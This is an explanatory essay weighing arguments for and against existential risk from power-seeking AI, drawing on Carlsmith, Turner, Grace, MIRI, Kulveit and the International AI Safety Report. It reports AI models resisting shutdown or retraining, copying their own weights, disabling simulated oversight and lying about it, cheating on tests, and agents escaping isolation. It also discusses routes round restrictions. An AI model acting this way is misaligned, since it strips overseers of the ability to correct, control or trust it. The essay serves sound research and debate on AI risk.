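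### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to cover every step of the argument. He gave each premise a rough probability of coming true by 2070, assuming the earlier premises were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents that can plan | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
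| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If the first two premises are true, which looks more likely now than in 2021, his original figures for the others give about 10%. Changing only the fourth figure to 10% would lower his original estimate to 0.8%.

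The Goodhart and capability-gap arguments bear mainly on the third and fifth premises. A misaligned agent looks attractive to use when its overseers cannot see what is wrong with its work, and its power can grow further if they do not notice in time. Neither argument explains much about why an agent would seek power.

### Different goals, the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and prevent changes to their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. In his version, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. For example, an AI trying to sell more milk and an AI trying to reduce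 the number of lorries on the road would both be more likely to succeed if nobody switched them off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds three claims in this argument, each stronger than the last.

1. Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
3. They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

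Only the last claim implies catastrophe, and it does not follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. For the last claim to hold, an AI would have to lack such restraints or want something badly enough to override them.

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will often be somewhat misaligned. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens nobody. The usual examples of worse misalignment involve crude goals. Stuart Russell, for instance, imagines a superintelligent AI that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, now an old model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He expects systems trained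 on nearly all areas of human knowledge to avoid such gross misunderstandings.

The best reply is that understanding a value differs from acting on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, makes this point in its essay *The Problem*, arguing that an AI can give the desired answers on an ethics test without having human values. Kouremetis's tests of hacking skill support a modest version of this argument, since some models cheated even after a detailed warning against it. But cheating on a test falls far short of what the third claim describes.

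MIRI also compares training with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until they invented junk food. By analogy, an AI might acquire aims that match the intended ones only under training conditions. The comparison makes odd aims plausible, but it doesn't show that an AI would seize power to pursue them, since most people who like junk food don't seek power to get it.

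### Would an agent protect its goals?

Goal preservation matters for oversight because developers correct a system by changing its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that a rational agent need not resist such changes. Suppose developers offer to retrain the milk-selling AI to care about profit. If it accepts, it will sell less milk, but by then selling milk will no longer be its goal. It never fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has at the time, so it has not been irrational.

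In an online discussion of the paper, one critic called this a dispute over the word "goal". The critic was worried about AI systems that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he could foresee the deaths before taking it. Similarly, if the milk-selling AI chooses whatever it expects to sell the most milk, it will reject the retraining, whether or not accepting it would count as irrational.

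The timing argument shows that rationality alone does not make an AI resist correction. Whether a particular AI resists depends on how it makes choices, which researchers can test. The argument largely does not apply to self-preservation or the pursuit of resources.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward in each. Its power in a state s measures how well it could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

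Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for s itself, V(s) is the total reward from s onwards if the agent acts perfectly, and γ is again the weight given to future rewards. The first factor keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards, a state with more options gives an agent at least as much power, and that moving towards more options tends to be optimal. Suppose an AI will end up either permanently switched off, running the northern warehouses, or running the southern ones, and these outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order. Being switched off is best in two of the six possible orders, and staying on is better in the other four. If staying on leads to 99 possible outcomes instead of two, being switched off is best in only 1% of the orders.

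They conclude that optimal agents would generally stop people from switching them off if they could, and conjecture that agents that care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad raises three objections.

He first argues that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity. If an AI were already trying to take control, its resistance to shutdown would help explain why people could not stop it, but the theorems do not show that it would try to take control. An agent might equally want to keep its options open for a benign purpose, such as saving whales.

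The second objection is a thought experiment in which developers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the AI counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland offers 98 outcomes and staying in the world offers two, the same way of counting implies that the AI would choose Dreamland in 98% of cases, which would easily solve the problem. Turner and colleagues could reply that a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, but then they could no longer infer much about shutdown by counting states.

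Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and rearranging those values does not show what it will do. Counting the rearrangements would be a good guide only if training picked goals roughly at random from all of them, and developers try hard to prevent that.

The later paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorems from perfect agents to a wide range of systems whose settings can direct them towards different outcomes. This answers the objection that no real AI is perfect, but not Thorstad's point about how training selects goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that trained systems will seek power under most reward functions, but only insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. An appendix to the original paper also shows that the move that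 gives an agent more power is not always the best one, because gaining power can be a detour.

Even an agent that values its options may have reasons to leave people in charge. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, which Thorstad cites, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study agents with random desires. Gallow also found some tendency to preserve options, but noted that disempowering humanity could eliminate some, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

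The theorems therefore explain why shutdown could be a problem for an agent with badly chosen goals, but they do not give a probability for Carlsmith's fourth premise.

### Systems that do not maximise anything

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questions whether useful AI systems need to pursue goals in this single-minded way. A thermostat pushes a room towards 20°C, but it does not acquire resources to secure its supply of heat. Grace thinks many systems may reliably bring about a result without looking for every possible way to achieve it. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways, and buyers of AI may have the same preference.

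Some writers expect an AI with inconsistent preferences to correct itself until it acts like a maximiser. Grace doubts that this would happen reliably. Suppose the AI prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and lowers their value to that of pears, its preferences are still circular.

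Grace also argues that an AI's values might be close enough to human ones, since people with different values mostly manage to live together. Some writers call human values fragile because a future that lacked just one of them, such as variety, might be worthless. Grace answers that a face without a nose would also look terrible, yet AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. People make the mistake of omitting a whole value when they write a list from memory, but systems that learn from examples don't typically do so.

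MIRI responds to the first argument by saying that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. A system that finishes a nine-month project has to keep finding ways around unexpected obstacles, and it may treat people who interfere as obstacles too. In one of the futures Grace described, buyers mostly want systems that answer requests without acting in the world. That future already looks dated because companies now sell agents. It is less clear whether these agents are becoming maximisers or just getting better at following instructions for longer periods.

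Extremal Goodhart suggests a reply to Grace's argument about faces. A program that draws typical faces stays close to its examples, but one that searches for the picture a face detector scores highest might find something no person would recognise as a face. An AI that acts roughly as a decent person would is like the first program, and a powerful planner that searches for whatever best satisfies its learned values is like the second. Her argument is therefore stronger for systems that imitate people than for systems under heavy optimisation pressure. Grace also accepts that an AI could end up with very different values if it only pretended to share its developers' aims during training.

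### Could people still stop it?

An AI with harmful aims also has to be able to carry them out. MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think 10,000 times as fast as people, so that each does about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but compares them to space probe engineers, who plan and simulate carefully so that they need few slow tests. It expects such a nation to win a conflict through better technology, as a modern army would defeat one from the 11th century.

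Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-range strategy only partly answer this. New technology can give an AI an advantage within months, without the AI having to forecast eight years ahead. The larger uncertainty is how much a fast-thinking AI can achieve before it has to wait for factories, materials and experiments.

A popular objection is that people would have many chances to intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from articles and interviews. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people should simply not build a malevolent, all-powerful computer. Others point out that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, that governments could refuse to give it weapons, and that somebody could turn it off.

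Swoboda and colleagues agree that people can prevent a disaster before anyone builds a superintelligence. They are sceptical that people could do so afterwards, because a superintelligence would by definition be much better than people at planning and persuasion. It could, for example, earn money on financial markets and spend it on what it needed. But this argument relies on a definition that makes the AI superior at both skills. An AI that was superhuman at mathematics but mediocre at persuasion might still depend on people who could refuse to help.

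The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They also distinguish what an AI can do from the power people give it. They argue that a company would not let a system make critical decisions until it had proved reliable in less important work, and that a system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail long before then. In the meantime, people could use audits, monitoring and limits on access, and much human work would consist of controlling AI.

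Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The near tie between professionals and bots in the Metaculus contest is consistent with the forecasting prediction, but the bots were far behind only a year earlier.

The most serious problem for their argument is that good behaviour in minor work may be poor evidence about major work. MIRI argues that giving a candidate power in a board game, while they know they are being watched, doesn't show whether they would abuse real power. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. AI systems also sometimes gain access that nobody decided to grant. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were supposed to be isolated. But the attack lasted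 days and investigators could study it afterwards, so it was a failure of control from which people recovered.

### One chance to get it right

MIRI differs most from its critics on whether developers could recover from a failure. Developers improve today's AI by letting it fail and correcting it. MIRI argues that this stops working once a failure could be fatal, so alignment methods would have to succeed on the "first critical try" with a system unlike any they had been tested on.

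In the comments on *The Problem*, a defender of the argument compared this to raising a dragon in a city. The owner gains some experience while the dragon is a harmless baby, but one day it will be able to burn down the city, and the owner's methods must work the first time they are used on an adult. This is true even if the dragon grows slowly. If two dozen things change as it grows, the owner might see early signs of twelve and foresee six more, but the other six would still be surprises.

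A critic replied that every safety method has to work in some situation where nobody has tested it, and that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Proponents of the argument have to explain why moving from an AI that cannot take over to one that can is likely to break methods that worked before. The critic agreed that there is good reason to expect this if the AI is deliberately waiting for its chance, but thought that otherwise, methods that have held up through many smaller increases in capability might well hold up through the next.

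They also disagreed about speed. One commenter thought a takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with AI of roughly human ability before it became vastly superhuman. Those years would help only if people could trust the AI's work, and Bowkis and colleagues found the same difficulty in automated safety research.

How important the first try is also depends on what counts as recovery. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible, because only the first kind leaves anything to plan for afterwards. The grocery company would be in the first situation if it could rebuild its planning department in two years at the cost of all its profits. It would be in the second if the AI controlled its money and could block every attempt to rebuild.

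Even if humans permanently lost control of AI, they would not necessarily go extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes. An argument that AI could cause extinction must explain why scattered populations could not survive or adapt, so evidence that AI could cause a severe disaster is not enough.

### Losing control without a rebellion

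Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways people could lose control. In the first, which is Goodhart's law applied to a whole society, no AI rebels. AI would make society much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure, but not much better at achieving others. It is easier to train an AI to reduce reported crime than actual crime, or to persuade people than to help them work out what is true. People would notice some of the failures and add new measures, but AI systems would learn to satisfy those too. Gradually, the pursuit of measurable goals would influence events more than human judgement. In the second, more abrupt scenario, AI systems that had learned to seek influence would turn against people during a crisis such as a war.

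The research group AI Impacts, where Grace works, sets out a simpler argument in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*.

1. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore hand most decisions to AI wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems can also gain decisions that nobody gave them, by manipulating situations.
4. If AI makes most decisions, people lose control of the future.
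5. A future that people do not control will be bad by human standards.

AI Impacts illustrates the difficulty with an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He has no adult he can trust, and he cannot tell from interviews or trial periods which candidates will look after him and which are only good at pretending they will.

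The main counterargument is that people already use software far superior to them without losing power. A route planner makes thousands of choices, but the driver decides where to go. The argument is good as long as people still set the destination and can tell whether they have arrived. It is weaker for the grocery AI's ten-year strategy, where the AI also recommends the company's goals and compiles the figures used to judge whether the company is meeting them.

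*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the expected outcome: people lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions, AI-generated content reshapes culture, and AI runs an effective state in which citizens have little say. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen through existing trends and incentives, without a sudden advance in AI or any hostile system.

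Better oversight of individual AI systems might not prevent this. Suppose every grocery chain has an AI that does exactly what the chain's directors ask, and the directors hand over more decisions because chains that do so grow faster. They could overrule their AI at any time, but they would lose ground to competitors each time they did. Chin and colleagues make the related point that people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI gains it.

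Jedlička objects that these accounts leave out how people would respond. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so in their account society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies, divided over them and changed course. Their response depends on how they interpret events, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run on a sound bank.

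There are already signs of such a response. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Anthropic postponed its next training run by six weeks. But that is a short delay, and resistance has to overcome competition. People also have to resist while institutions still depend on them, since a strike has little force once AI can do the work. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that gradual disempowerment will proceed smoothly, but opposition could fail or lead to serious conflict.

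### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

More than 100 experts contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report gives no single probability for loss of control. Some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others think AI will never develop the capabilities needed for loss of control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it.

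In February 2026, they judged that AI showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would allow loss of control. In laboratory tests, models had switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. One had copied what it took to be its own code and weights to a new server. But models usually failed in basic ways or were caught. Loss of control would require them to combine several such abilities over long periods in the real world.

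Part of that assessment soon became outdated. Bengio and colleagues noted that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, and that the length of task they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November, METR's estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months, and the best models could finish about a week's work. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed new studies of AI systems that resist shutdown or copy themselves, and treated these behaviors as early warning signs to track. It also warned that people could lose control by deliberately releasing a highly capable agent.

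Bengio and colleagues give deployment as much attention as the AI itself. The danger is greater if an AI works on critical systems, has many ways to affect the world and is allowed to take consequential actions, such as running code or making payments. A developer can limit all of these without solving alignment, though this also makes the AI less useful. The report's section on loss of control covers only cases in which AI systems undermine control. The report treats gradual loss of control, in which people come to rely too much on AI, as a separate risk.

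### Extinction-level Goodhart

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, discuss an extinction-level version of Goodhart's law, the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The hypothesis concerns only unlimited optimisation, which may be impossible in practice, so someone could accept it and still expect no disaster from real AI.

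They set out a typical argument for the hypothesis.

1. Any attempt to specify what people value will be imperfect, because ideas such as "happiness" or even "human" are hard to define exactly.
2. An agent with an imperfect goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. People depend on those surroundings, so extreme disruption would kill them. The agent might also remove people because they object.
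4. Restrictions would not hold a sufficiently powerful agent, because the world offers too many ways around them.

To illustrate the last premise, they imagine a robot that has to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had thought of. Repeatedly revising the goal, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, may not be enough either. Kovarik and colleagues note that an AI under continual human feedback can come to maximise human approval over the long run.

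They then ask what a model would have to contain to test this argument. A model with a stationary moon, however precise, cannot test the claim that a rocket will miss the moon because it moves. Similarly, a model of extinction risk needs the following features.

- Human values have to be hard to define within it. A model with buttons labelled "help" and "harm" assumes the difficulty away.
- The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything.
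- Something in the model can represent human extinction.
- The agent has at least one realistic way around restrictions, such as other agents it can influence or the ability to copy itself.

Researchers must also try to make the model reflect reality. A rigorous proof requires them to work out the agent's best strategy exactly, and each of the other features makes that harder. The real world has all of these features but is far too complicated to solve, and the models that mathematicians can solve lack most of them. Experiments would avoid the mathematics but might require increasingly powerful AI and so create the risk they were meant to measure. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction risk from AI, if it exists, might be invisible to current scientific methods.

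This weakens much of the theoretical evidence for alarm. Turner and colleagues' agent moves between abstract states in a world without people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model represents the things people value as numbers fixed in advance. These models show how a mechanism could work, but they can't show that it would lead to extinction.

Reassuring results lose just as much of their value as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that extreme optimisation would be fatal, and then sees an agent do no harm in a simple simulation. If the simulation gives the agent no realistic way around its restrictions, it might show no harm 99% of the time if the danger is imaginary and 95% of the time if it is real. The result should lower their estimate only to 49%. A simulation designed to end in disaster would be equally uninformative, because it would end that way whether or not the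 danger was real.

If no experiment can detect a risk, confident predictions about it are also poorly supported, including MIRI's estimate that extinction is at least 90% likely without aggressive action by governments. The most extreme claim is the hardest to test. Kovarik and colleagues suggest dividing the question into smaller ones that simpler models can answer, and researchers can use ordinary tests to study many of the steps towards loss of control. They can measure how often agents resist shutdown or evade monitoring at today's level of optimisation. The grocery company could switch off its AI for a week each year to see whether its staff can still run the warehouses.
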